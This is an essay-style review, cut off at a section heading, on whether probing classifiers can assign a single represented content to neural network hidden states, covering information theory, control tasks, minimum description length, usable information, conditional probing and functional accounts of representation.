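# Whether decoding probes can assign a single content to hidden states of neural networks

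## Hidden states, probes and the question of content

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers (the weights), adds up the products, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes a new list to the next layer. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the weights by gradually adjusting them until the outputs are right, so the numbers computed between input and output, called activations, have no labels showing what they represent. A hidden state is the vector, or ordered list, of activations at a given layer and, in a network that processes sequences, at a given position or time step. A language model has one such vector per layer for every word or word fragment in its input.

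Probes are one of the most common tools researchers use to find out what these vectors stand for. A probe, or decoder, is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen variable from hidden states, while leaving the network itself unchanged. When the probe succeeds, they often say that the hidden state represents the variable. But probes trained on other variables usually succeed on the same state too. The dispute is over what, if anything, makes one of those variables the one the state represents.

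### Training and scoring a probe

To train a probe, researchers run the network on a large set of inputs, save the hidden states, and label each input with the true value of the variable. They fit the probe to most of these pairs and score its predictions on the rest. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, gives the example of a network that classifies the sentiment of a text. A probe on its hidden states might predict whether each word is a noun or a verb, which the network was not trained to output.

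The simplest probe is linear. In the standard form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give for it, the probe multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix of learned numbers W and adds a learned constant c. If the variable is a category, the softmax function then turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

ẑ = softmax(Wh + c)

If the variable is a quantity, the probe has no softmax. A nonlinear probe has one or more layers of its own between h and the prediction, so it can detect patterns that no weighted sum could.

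*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studies CODI, a model that works through multi-step problems in hidden vectors instead of written-out reasoning. Each vector has 256 numbers. Each probe is a single 50-by-256 matrix that predicts a target, a whole number from 0 to 49, so random guessing scores 2%. For problems with seven inputs, the researchers trained 896 probes, one for each combination of position, depth and target. The fourteen targets were the seven inputs, the six intermediate results and the final answer, and the researchers used the same hidden states for all of them.

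Belinkov asks how to interpret a probe's score of 87.8. The answer depends on how it compares with a baseline, such as the score from always guessing the most common label or from training the same probe on a network with random weights. A variable is decodable when a probe of a stated kind predicts it from the hidden state better than a proper baseline. The kind of probe matters because when a linear probe fails, the hidden state may still contain the information in another format. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones, across several languages. Probes also can't find variables that nobody has labeled.

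### Vehicles and contents

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation, the internal thing that does the representing, and its content, the external condition it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In a neural network, the vehicle might be a hidden state, or one direction in the space of possible hidden states, and the content might be dogs, the colour red or the past tense.

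Machine learning researchers often blur the distinction between a part of a network and what that part represents. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from well-known papers in which "feature" sometimes means a part of the network and sometimes a thing in the picture that the network detects. "Representation" has a similar problem. Many researchers use it for any intermediate activations, which makes every hidden state a representation by definition but leaves open what it represents.

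Williams and colleagues ask the usual philosophical question of what makes something represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. The answer might lie in how the vehicle, the state that does the representing, relates to inputs, outputs, training examples or other vehicles. It is not obvious that a probe can settle which of these relations matters, since the researcher supplies its labels. If every cat in the dataset is cat-shaped and nothing else is, then "cat" and "cat-shaped thing" label the same examples, and one probe fits both equally well.

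### Counting information in bits

"The state contains information about the variable" sounds weaker than "the state represents the variable", and it has the advantage of an exact definition. The theory goes back to Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, a paper about telegraphs, telephones and the like. Its basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable X before anyone looks:

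H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values x, and p(x) is the probability of each. Entropy is measured here in bits, and a fair coin has one bit. A digit that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 has log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, which is roughly how many well-chosen yes-or-no questions it takes to identify the digit.

Now suppose someone learns a second variable, Y. The uncertainty that remains about X, on average over the values of Y, is the conditional entropy H(X|Y). Mutual information is the drop:

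I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

It is zero when the two variables are independent, and it equals the whole of H(X) when Y settles X completely.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that a probe estimates the mutual information between a label X and a hidden state Y, which equals H(X) − H(X|Y). Nobody can compute H(X|Y) directly for a real hidden state, because the true probabilities are unknown. But apart from sampling error, a probe's cross-entropy (the average number of bits needed to encode the true labels using its predictions) is never lower than H(X|Y). Subtracting it from H(X) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a poor probe understates how much information about the label the state contains.

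There is also a ceiling. If Z is computed from Y alone, then Z cannot contain more information about X than Y does. This is the data-processing inequality, and Xie, in *Lecture 4*, of a Duke University course on information theory, sums it up as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". The proof takes one line. The information that Y and Z jointly give about X splits up in two ways:

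I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

The last term is the information Z adds about X once Y is known, which is zero because Z came from Y alone. The second term cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) is at most I(X;Y).

Each layer of a network works only from the layer before, so it can preserve or lose information about the input but cannot add any. This limit applies to the layer as a whole; in a language model, the vector at one word can still gain information about the rest of the sentence from other positions. Pimentel and colleagues apply the whole-layer limit to BERT, a widely studied language model. They assume that no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors, which is a mild assumption because real-valued vectors can differ by very small amounts. One could then, in principle, recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as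 the raw text does, and BERT's processing adds none.

That seems like a good reason not to equate content with mutual information. A printed page holds all the information about its own grammar, but few people would say that the ink represents the subject of the verb as such. Shannon wrote at the start that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." Mutual information measures how much one variable narrows down another, and it applies equally well to every variable correlated with the state.

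### The two-stage addition network

A toy example shows the problem clearly because everything in it is known. A network takes two independent digits, a and b, each drawn uniformly from 0 to 9. Stage 1 holds the digits as two numbers, and stage 2 holds only their sum. The output indicates whether the sum is at least ten, which determines whether to carry a one in column addition.

A linear probe trained on stage 1 to predict the sum will learn a weight of 1 for both a and b, and it will be right on all hundred possible inputs. But the probe does the addition, since the network has not added anything at stage 1. Another probe, with weights of 1 and −1, reads off the difference a − b equally accurately, though the network never computes the difference. A third, which checks whether a + b is above 9.5, gives the network's final answer before the network has done any work on it. Barez and colleagues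 warn that the success of a highly nonlinear probe may show only that a property is *computable from* the state, not that it is *encoded in* it. In this example, even a linear probe raises that worry.

Stage 2 raises the opposite problem. The network has now discarded the digits and kept only their sum, but a probe for *a* can still do better than chance because the sum limits what *a* could have been. A sum of 0 means that *a* was 0, and a sum of 18 means that it was 9, while a sum of 9 allows any of the ten digits. A sum *s* allows *n* = 10 − |*s* − 9| values of *a*, all equally likely, so a probe can be right at most one time in *n*. That sum occurs with probability *n*/100. Each of the nineteen possible sums therefore adds at most (*n*/100) × (1/*n*) = 1/100 to the probe's accuracy, for a maximum of 19%, compared with 10% by chance.

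In bits, the uncertainty about a that remains once the sum is known is the average of log₂ n, weighted by n/100, which comes to 2.61. The sum therefore carries 3.32 − 2.61 = 0.71 bits about a. The same calculation works for the output:

| Where | What it holds | Entropy of the state | Information about a | Best accuracy in guessing a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | a and b | 6.64 bits | 3.32 bits | 100% |
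| Stage 2 | a + b | 4.03 bits | 0.71 bits | 19% |
| Output | whether a + b is at least 10 | 0.99 bits | 0.28 bits | 19% |

The information about a falls at every step, as the data-processing inequality requires, but the probe's accuracy does not. Guessing 9 whenever the sum is at least ten, and 0 otherwise, is correct 19% of the time and needs only the output. Accuracy depends only on the single best guess, not on how the remaining uncertainty is spread, so two states with the same probe score can differ by more than a factor of two in how much information about a they contain.

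By the definition above, a is decodable from stage 2. Accuracy is nine points above chance, and with enough inputs any statistical test would confirm that the difference is real. But b meets the definition equally well, and both meet it only because a sum constrains its parts.

### The same gap in a trained network

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, make the same point with trained networks rather than hand-built ones. Their networks were transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and the task was to find the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 0, the answer is 15. The textbook formula is ⌊N/Bᴰ⌋ mod B, which means raising B to the power D, dividing N by the result, rounding down, and taking the remainder on division by B. Three networks, trained from different random starts, averaged 99.83% correct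 on combinations of N and B absent from their training data.

Linear probes decoded the steps of the formula from the hidden states at the position in the prompt where D appears. They predicted Bᴰ with an R² (the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for) of 1.00 and the quotient N/Bᴰ with an R² of 0.96. Unlike the sum in the addition network, these steps are not weighted sums of the inputs, so a linear fit to N, B and D reached an R² of only 0.50 for the quotient. Darade and Thorat also ran the probes on the same networks before training, with random weights, and could still decode the intermediate steps substantially, in some cases nearly as well as after training, which weakens the evidence that the trained network follows the formula.

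They also intervened on the network, deliberately changing its internal workings to see how its behaviour changed. They replaced the information that the output positions read from the position of D with the corresponding information from a different prompt. When the other prompt differed only in N or only in B, the answer never changed. When it differed only in D, the network gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. Since the quotient depends on all three numbers, the output positions were not reading it from the position of D, even though a probe could easily decode it there. This result covers only that route through the network, which may still use a quotient elsewhere, though a wider search found mostly separate paths for N, B and D that joined only late.

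### What does each stage represent?

Part of the disagreement is about how much the word "represents" should imply. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes three strengths of claim. A variable is weakly decodable if a probe predicts it on fresh data of the same kind, strongly decodable if the same probe still works after someone alters the inputs the variable depends on, and steerable if the model uses the signal to make decisions, so that editing it changes what the model does. In the addition network, the sum is both weakly and strongly decodable at stage 1, before the network has added anything. Changing either digit there can also change the output, so the third test may not exclude the sum either.

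People have defended three answers to the question. The most permissive is that a state represents whatever a probe can decode from it, so stage 1 represents the digits, the sum, the difference and the final answer all at once. Representation in this sense may come in degrees, measured by usable information (the information that a restricted family of probes can extract). A stricter answer is that a state represents what the network uses it for, which is the digits at stage 1 and the sum at stage 2. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) supports this view by distinguishing all the information decodable from a state from the part that later computation uses, and the philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed explicit criteria for it. The third answer is that a state may not represent any single thing, because the available facts can fit two or more contents equally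 well (the indeterminacy of content). Williams and colleagues make a related argument that a network need not have one true decomposition into parts, only decompositions that serve different explanatory purposes better or worse.

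## The view that a state represents what can be read from it

The view that a state represents whatever can be read from it is nearly as old as probing. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted linear probes at many depths in several image classifiers. Each probe predicted the image's class, as the network itself had learned to do. They suggested thinking of the probes as thermometers that take readings in many places at once. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into a thousand classes, the probes' error rate fell at almost every step, from 99% on the raw pixels to 77% halfway through the network and 31% at the deepest point they measured.

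No layer can add information about a network's input, so the probes must have been measuring something other than the amount of information. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a hex dump of the same picture (the bytes of the file written out as text). The hex dump contains at least as much information about the lion, but a person could not quickly recognize the lion from it. On their account, deep networks convert the input into a format that is easy to compute with, and probes measure how far this conversion has progressed.

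### The network as its own reader

Whether information in a hidden state is usable depends on what reads it. In a neural network, later layers read the state, and each typically starts with weighted sums, as a linear probe does. So if a linear probe can extract a variable from the state, a unit in the next layer could extract it with the same weights. If only a large nonlinear probe can extract the variable, the network would need more computation to use it. This is the best reason to think that probes measure something about the network beyond the statistics of its inputs, namely what information it has made available to its later layers.

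Linear readouts can work even when nobody trains them. A language model uses a matrix to turn its last hidden state into word predictions. The logit lens, described in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026), applies that same matrix to earlier states, and the results already resemble predictions of the next word. The paper attributes the general success of linear methods to architectural constraints.

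*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) applies the argument to probe design, proposing that a probe should copy the architecture of the component that reads the state. But if that component is powerful enough to extract everything, the probe again measures total information. Ten layers in a row can extract much more than one, and a state halfway through a deep network feeds all the layers above it. Anyone who holds the view therefore has to say which reader they mean, and choosing the next layer lets probes distinguish what can be read from the total information in the state. Even then, the network may never use the information available to it, so interventions are needed to test whether it does.

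### Control tasks

The obvious worry is that the probe, rather than the network, computes the content. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", as *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) explains. A good enough decoder could identify objects from activity in the retina, but that wouldn't show that the retina recognises them. Researchers have proposed several ways of controlling for a probe's capacity, which is how much it can compute on its own.

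*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests probes on a task that the network could not have learned in training. The probes read hidden states from ELMo, an early language model that gives each word a vector that depends on its sentence. The real task was to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition throughout. A probe can solve this task only by identifying the word from its vector and memorising that word's tag. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

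| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, weights limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes are equally accurate on the real task. But the one with 1,000 hidden units predicts random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo organises its vectors by part of speech. On a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe of this type scored 92.3%, and 93.0% on the random version. Shrinking the hidden layer helped, but the usual way of restraining a probe, dropout, which switches off random units during training, made little difference.

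Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that this alone could explain its higher accuracy, since most words nearly always have the same part of speech. The other methods can also be used to judge which of the two layers better represents parts of speech, so the question is a useful test.

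Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the state genuinely encodes the property. That seems too strong, because selectivity only rules out memorisation by the probe. In the two-stage addition network, a linear probe for the difference between the digits would be highly selective, since it could never memorise random labels for a hundred pairs of digits. But the network never computes that difference.

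Selectivity can also mislead in the other direction. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this to the mistaken assumption that random labels are unrelated to the state. Each word's label is chosen at random, but it still depends on the word, and the state contains the word.

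Researchers still use control tasks, and the better ones now test for a particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other (AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one).

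### Charging for the probe

Comparing accuracies is a crude way to account for the probe's own contribution. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, charge for it directly. Suppose Alice has a set of hidden states with their labels, Bob has only the states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they already share a probe that gives probability p(y|x) to label y in state x, the cost is the probe's total cross-entropy:

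L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ)

But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the cost of conveying it has to go into the total. The online code does this without ever sending the probe's weights. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels with no help from a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both of them train the same probe on those labels, Alice uses it to encode the next block, and they retrain on everything sent so far. The blocks grow until the data run out. If t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probe after block i, the length is

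L(online) = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | states in block i+1)

If a probe learns from few examples, the later blocks of labels take few bits to send. The variational code includes the probe's weights in the code length. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a distribution α over possible weights, and training yields a narrower distribution β. The code length is the divergence KL(β‖α) plus the expected number of bits needed to send the labels. Weights that need to be precise take more bits.

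Voita and Titov applied both codes to the control task of Hewitt and Liang, with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. These are the results for the online code, in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, part of speech | Accuracy, control | Code, part of speech | Code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors without context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
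| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the code for the random tags is much longer. The variational method also prunes unnecessary units from the probe, and at layer 0 it cut the two hidden layers to 33 and 49 units for the real tags and to 214 and 137 for the random ones. When Voita and Titov repeated the layer 0 comparison with ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random task in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real task in all ten.

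Code length also separated trained networks from random ones better than accuracy did. A probe on ELMo's first layer reached 95.7% accuracy on a larger part-of-speech dataset when the weights above the word vectors were random, and 97.8% when they were trained. The online code was 294 thousand bits long for the random network and 192 thousand for the trained one. The online and variational codes mostly agreed, except on coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing), where the variational code for the second layer was slightly shorter with random weights than with trained ones.

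Layer 1 has the shorter code for parts of speech, so on the test question code length agrees with accuracy and not with selectivity. Code length and selectivity disagree because selectivity penalises a layer for making words easy to identify and code length doesn't. We therefore can't say how well a layer represents parts of speech without first deciding whether easy access to the word itself should count.

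### The case for the best available probe

Pimentel and colleagues think that researchers who want a tight bound on mutual information should use the best probe they can train, rather than deliberately weakening it. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a successful probe shows that the state encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. On the mutual-information account, there is no difference between these two possibilities, because a probe can learn to predict the labels from the state only if the state contains information about them.

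They also object to control tasks, because giving each word one fixed tag removes the ambiguity that makes language interesting and leaves a task that a lookup table with no trained weights can solve. They add that selectivity penalises memorisation, although knowing a language involves a great deal of memorising, starting with its words. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds that randomising the labels and randomising the states are equivalent controls, so the two camps differ less on this point.

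Their alternative is to measure how many bits a state adds to a simpler baseline, which they call the gain:

G = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

Here T is the label, R the state, and c(R) a version of the state stripped of context, such as a fixed vector for the word. In theory the gain can't be negative, since c(R) is computed from R. But when a multilingual version of BERT was compared with one set of fixed word vectors, the estimated gain for parts of speech was positive in only five of eleven languages. It was 0.16 bits in English and −0.13 bits in Turkish. The information had to be in BERT's states, but the best of 50 trained probes could not extract all of it with the data available.

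I think that result undermines the position. A perfect probe would find the same information in every layer that loses none, and Pimentel and colleagues accept that it would reveal something about language but nothing about the network. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) makes the problem worse by arguing that different prompts always lead to different hidden states. The differences real probes find between states are in how hard the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues end by calling for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, which defenders of simple probes already wanted.

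### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a definition. They start by fixing a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who sees X but can only use predictors in V is

H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

where f[x](y) is the probability that f gives to the true value y after seeing x. (Strictly it is an infimum, since the best predictor may only be approachable.) H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors in V that ignore X. Usable information is the difference:

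I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V, the set of allowed predictors, contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear predictions with Gaussian errors of fixed size, usable information is proportional to R², which means that many published probe scores already measure it. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated well from finite data when V is simple enough, whereas mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors with many dimensions.

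Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow as a network processes its input. Suppose a state holds two independent signs, a and b, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a probe must predict whether they match. The state determines the answer, so the mutual information between them is one bit. But knowing either sign alone leaves the odds of a match at fifty-fifty, so the best linear probe does no better than one that ignores the state, and the linearly usable information is zero. If a later layer computes the product ab, which is +1 when the signs match and −1 when they don't, a linear probe can predict the answer perfectly and the linearly usable information rises to one bit.

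The data-processing inequality doesn't rule out a layer making information more usable to a limited probe, because it assumes unlimited predictors. Suppose a layer t turns X into t(X), and a probe f predicts Y from t(X). Then "apply t, then f" is a way of predicting Y from X, so X is at least as useful as t(X) to anyone allowed to do both. But if V, the set of allowed predictors, contains only linear probes, "apply t, then f" is usually not in V, and the network has done a step that the probe could not. Xu and colleagues compare this to decryption, which adds no information in Shannon's sense to an intercepted message but makes it readable.

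This definition fits the rising accuracy that Alain and Bengio found, and it captures the idea of a network making variables available to itself. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the same definition and notes that a state can have high total information about a variable but little that is linearly usable. However, the measure misses some of what a network computes, because usable information grows only when the network does something the probe could not do. In the addition network, a linear probe can fully decode the sum before the network adds anything, so the measure would not register the addition.

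### Conditional probing

Another difficulty is that a state may carry information about a variable that the baseline lacks, even when a probe on the state scores lower. Suppose a state marks the part of speech only of words whose part of speech is ambiguous. Most words aren't ambiguous, so a probe on this state would do worse than a probe on the bare word, and subtracting the word's score from the state's would give a negative result. But the state contains information about parts of speech that the word alone does not.

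Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, fix this by giving the baseline to both probes. One probe receives the baseline vector B joined to the hidden state R. The other receives B joined to a row of zeros. Subtracting the second score from the first estimates

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, R)

which is what the state adds for a reader who already has B. The state loses nothing for leaving out what B supplies.

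The same study returned to the question about ELMo's layers, using linear probes with the context-free word vectors as B. On coarse parts of speech, the older method of subtracting scores gives 0.20 bits for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2, while conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20. Layer 1 still leads, but most of its original lead came from easier access to the word. In RoBERTa, a later model with twelve layers above the word vectors, the older method shows part-of-speech information fading in the deeper layers. The information that fades is mainly what the word vectors already supplied, and the information that comes from context lasts much deeper.

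Hewitt and colleagues also reply to Pimentel and colleagues. They argue that if every possible sentence were numbered, a sentence's number would have exactly as much mutual information with any grammatical property as BERT's states do. Since the two are not equally useful, they conclude that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. They don't say which family V is the right one, and treat the choice as a hypothesis about the format in which the network stores a property. Measuring description length requires a similar choice, because someone still has to pick the kind of probe that Alice and Bob will train.

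### What equivalent models share

If V is a free choice, the contents that the view assigns might reflect the researcher's taste in probes. Recent mathematical work limits that worry for the last layer of a language model. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, consider two models that give the same output scores for every input. Each computes its scores by multiplying its final hidden state by a matrix, so

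W₁h₁(x) = W₂h₂(x) for every input x

The derivation assumes that the two models' final states have the same number of dimensions, that neither output matrix, W₁ or W₂, discards any of them, and that the first model's states span the whole space. Because W₂ discards nothing, some matrix L undoes it, and multiplying both sides of W₂h₂(x) = W₁h₁(x) by L gives h₂(x) = LW₁h₁(x). The same step works in the other direction, so A = LW₁ is invertible. When the output layer also adds constants, the relation becomes h₂ = Ah₁ + b, an invertible affine map that can stretch, rotate, shear and shift the states.

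If a linear probe with weights w reads a variable from the first model, a probe with weights A⁻ᵀw (the inverse transpose of A times w), plus a suitable constant, gives the same score on every input to the second. Linear probes can therefore read exactly the same information from the final states of both models. A probe that reads a single neuron may have no single-neuron equivalent in the other model, because the map can spread that neuron's value over all the others. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) had reached the related conclusion that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all language models that predict the same word probabilities or in none of them.

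The theorem doesn't single out linear probes. Lee and Kondor show that if a family of probes has finitely many adjustable weights, its predictions are linear in those weights, and every affine map preserves the family, then it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the degree 1 case, and the degree 2 family is just as stable. Lee and Kondor also encoded two signs in 64-dimensional vectors and tested whether probes could tell if the signs matched. Linear probes were right 50.1% of the time, and quadratic probes were always right. Probes of different degrees can therefore read different things from the same state, and mathematics alone can't determine which degree corresponds to what the network itself reads.

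The result also covers only the final layer, and the authors expect that middle layers may follow other rules. Even where an equivalent probe exists, a researcher may not find it. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) proves a similar preservation result for transformations of one model's states, and adds that what a probe finds in a finite sample still depends on the fitting method and the data. More important for the question of content, an affine map preserves all linear readouts together. The set of readable variables is therefore not an artifact of the coordinates, but the map doesn't reduce the number of variables in it.

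### What training makes easier to read

Random networks have been a problem for probing from the start. Alain and Bengio found that in a small digit-recognition network with random weights, the probe's error fell from 8% at the input to 2% in the deeper layers. If usable information measures what a network has made available, it ought to matter whether the information became available through training.

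Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, compared trained and random weights on a different target, a layer's own input. For each convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same filters across an image), they passed small patches of its input through the layer and trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the patches from the output. They tested nine image-classification architectures trained on ImageNet, plus four versions trained on smaller image collections. They gave the same patches to a counterpart of each trained layer with random weights, and measured reconstruction with R².

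In 10 of the 13 models, the trained layers preserved less of their input, on average, than layers with random weights. The average difference ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in one version of ResNet18. Most of the negative differences are small, and the 95% interval excludes zero for only three of the ten. A bigger decoder recovers more from layers that compress their input, so the absolute figures are lower bounds. The comparison between trained and random weights is more robust, and kept its sign in 18 of 20 checks with a much larger decoder.

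In a trained network, the class of the picture becomes much more readable with depth, while the details of a layer's input are often slightly less readable than they would be with random weights. This difference helps the view, because if every variable became more readable together, probe scores would show only that the network had reformatted its input. Instead, we can learn something from the scores about what training favoured, although a layer that drops detail may still keep more than the task requires.

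### When a probe fails

If a state represents what can be read from it, then it doesn't represent what can't be read, so a failed probe ought to be informative too. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows how much that inference requires. The study tested whether a language model, Gemma-4-31B-it, has information about the route it does not take when it chooses between two routes through a small graph. A probe examined the model's hidden state just before it answered. The probe had to identify the second stop on the rejected route in both graphs of a matched pair. It succeeded in 2.0% of pairs, compared with about 2.8% for guessing and 19.5% for a baseline that used simple features of the text and the model's choice.

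In follow-up tests, linear probes could read the model's choice from the hidden states almost perfectly (0.97 to 1.00), and the gap in reward between the routes with a score of about 0.93. But the original probe failed even at the much easier task of identifying the label of the first stop on the chosen route, which was printed in the prompt. It compared the hidden state with a static vector for each candidate label, taken from the model's vocabulary without any context. When Sion replaced these vectors with the model's activations at the place where it had read each label, accuracy on the first stop rose from near chance to about 0.96.

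The model hadn't changed, so the first failure came from the probe's format. The strongest version of the view would also predict this failure, because language models move information between words by attention, which compares a vector at one position with vectors computed in context at others. A probe that uses contextual vectors is closer to attention than one that uses static vectors.

The repair created a new problem because the contextual vectors already contained information about the graph. A control given only those vectors and the model's choice could identify some labels perfectly. Only two labels were possible at the second stop, so a probe could also find the one on the rejected route by finding the chosen one and taking the other. Sion therefore built pairs of graphs in which the rejected route changed while the choice and the relevant label vectors stayed bit-for-bit identical.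 The new probe first had to pass a positive control, a test on a variable it should be able to read. It scored 0.399 against a required 0.80, so Sion treated its failure on the rejected route as inconclusive. With more data and a different layer, it scored 0.886 and passed. Its accuracy on the rejected route was then 0.521, which was not statistically significantly different from chance (0.5).

The last failure is much stronger evidence than the first, because the same probe had just read comparable variables from the same place. But it still concerns only one kind of probe, one layer and one position. This limit isn't a problem for the reading view, because on that view the claim was always relative to a reader. The result means that this reader can't get the variable from this state. To conclude that the network has no representation of the rejected route, one would need to rule out every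 reader the network contains.

### A list instead of a content

Even if researchers agree on a reader, condition on a sensible baseline and check their failures, they end up with a long list of variables for any hidden state, each with a score. Picking the variable with the highest score doesn't give the state a single content, because ranking by bits always favours the more detailed variable. A probe that reads a random digit perfectly scores 3.32 bits, one that reads whether the digit is at least five scores 1 bit, and one that reads two independent digits scores 6.64 bits. Dividing by each variable's entropy gives all three a score of 100%, so they tie.

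People who hold this view can reasonably reply that they never claimed a state has a single content. A hidden state in a language model may have to serve many later computations at once, and asking which one thing it represents is a bit like asking which one fact a railway timetable contains. On this account, a researcher who reports the scores and the reader they are relative to has fully described what the state represents. It follows that the addition network's state also represents the difference between the digits, even though nothing in the network subtracts. Some people will accept this, but anyone who doesn't needs a condition on content that goes beyond what a reader could extract.

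## The view that a state represents what the network uses it for

A person's heart rate carries information about how anxious they are, and green leaves carry information about past sunlight. Few people would say that leaves represent sunlight in the way a brain might. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give both examples to explain why many philosophers think that representing something takes more than carrying information about it.

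The information a state carries also doesn't determine its content, in either brains or artificial networks. For example, the firing of one simple cell in the visual cortex correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a small piece of texture. Information alone also can't explain misrepresentation. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image will at first reach left for things on their right, and it seems natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where those things are. But flipping an image removes no information, so their internal states carry as much information about location as anyone else's. Sebastián and Artiga also argue in *Information and Metacognition* that purely informational theories cannot explain representation satisfactorily.

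Philosophers usually add that a state's content depends on its function. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, repeat an example from Karen Neander. Toads have a perceptual state that fires in response to small, dark, moving objects, and natural selection favoured it because it helped toads catch flies. On teleosemantic theories, which derive content from function, the state therefore represents small, dark, moving things, and it is in error if it fires at anything else. A neural network has no evolutionary history, but it has a task, and one can ask what a hidden state contributes to that task.

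### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned this idea into tests that use probes. She considers a system S performing a task D, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. She divides the system at the hidden state. The upstream part turns an input s into a vector h(s), and the downstream part turns h(s) into the output S(s). In a language model, these could be the layers below and above a chosen point.

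The vehicle is the whole pattern of activations, meaning the vectors for all the inputs in the task. A single vector carries no information by itself, since it is informative only relative to some way of decoding it. Harding proposes three criteria for saying that the pattern represents a property Z, such as part of speech:

- Information: the pattern carries information about Z.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
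- Misrepresentation: a vector could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z for some input.

She offers these three criteria as building blocks for a theory rather than as necessary and sufficient conditions. Under the information criterion, it should be possible to train a successful probe, one whose average loss on new inputs is below a threshold. People who think a state represents whatever a probe can read from it could accept this criterion alone. The other two criteria require interventions.

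### The ablate intervention

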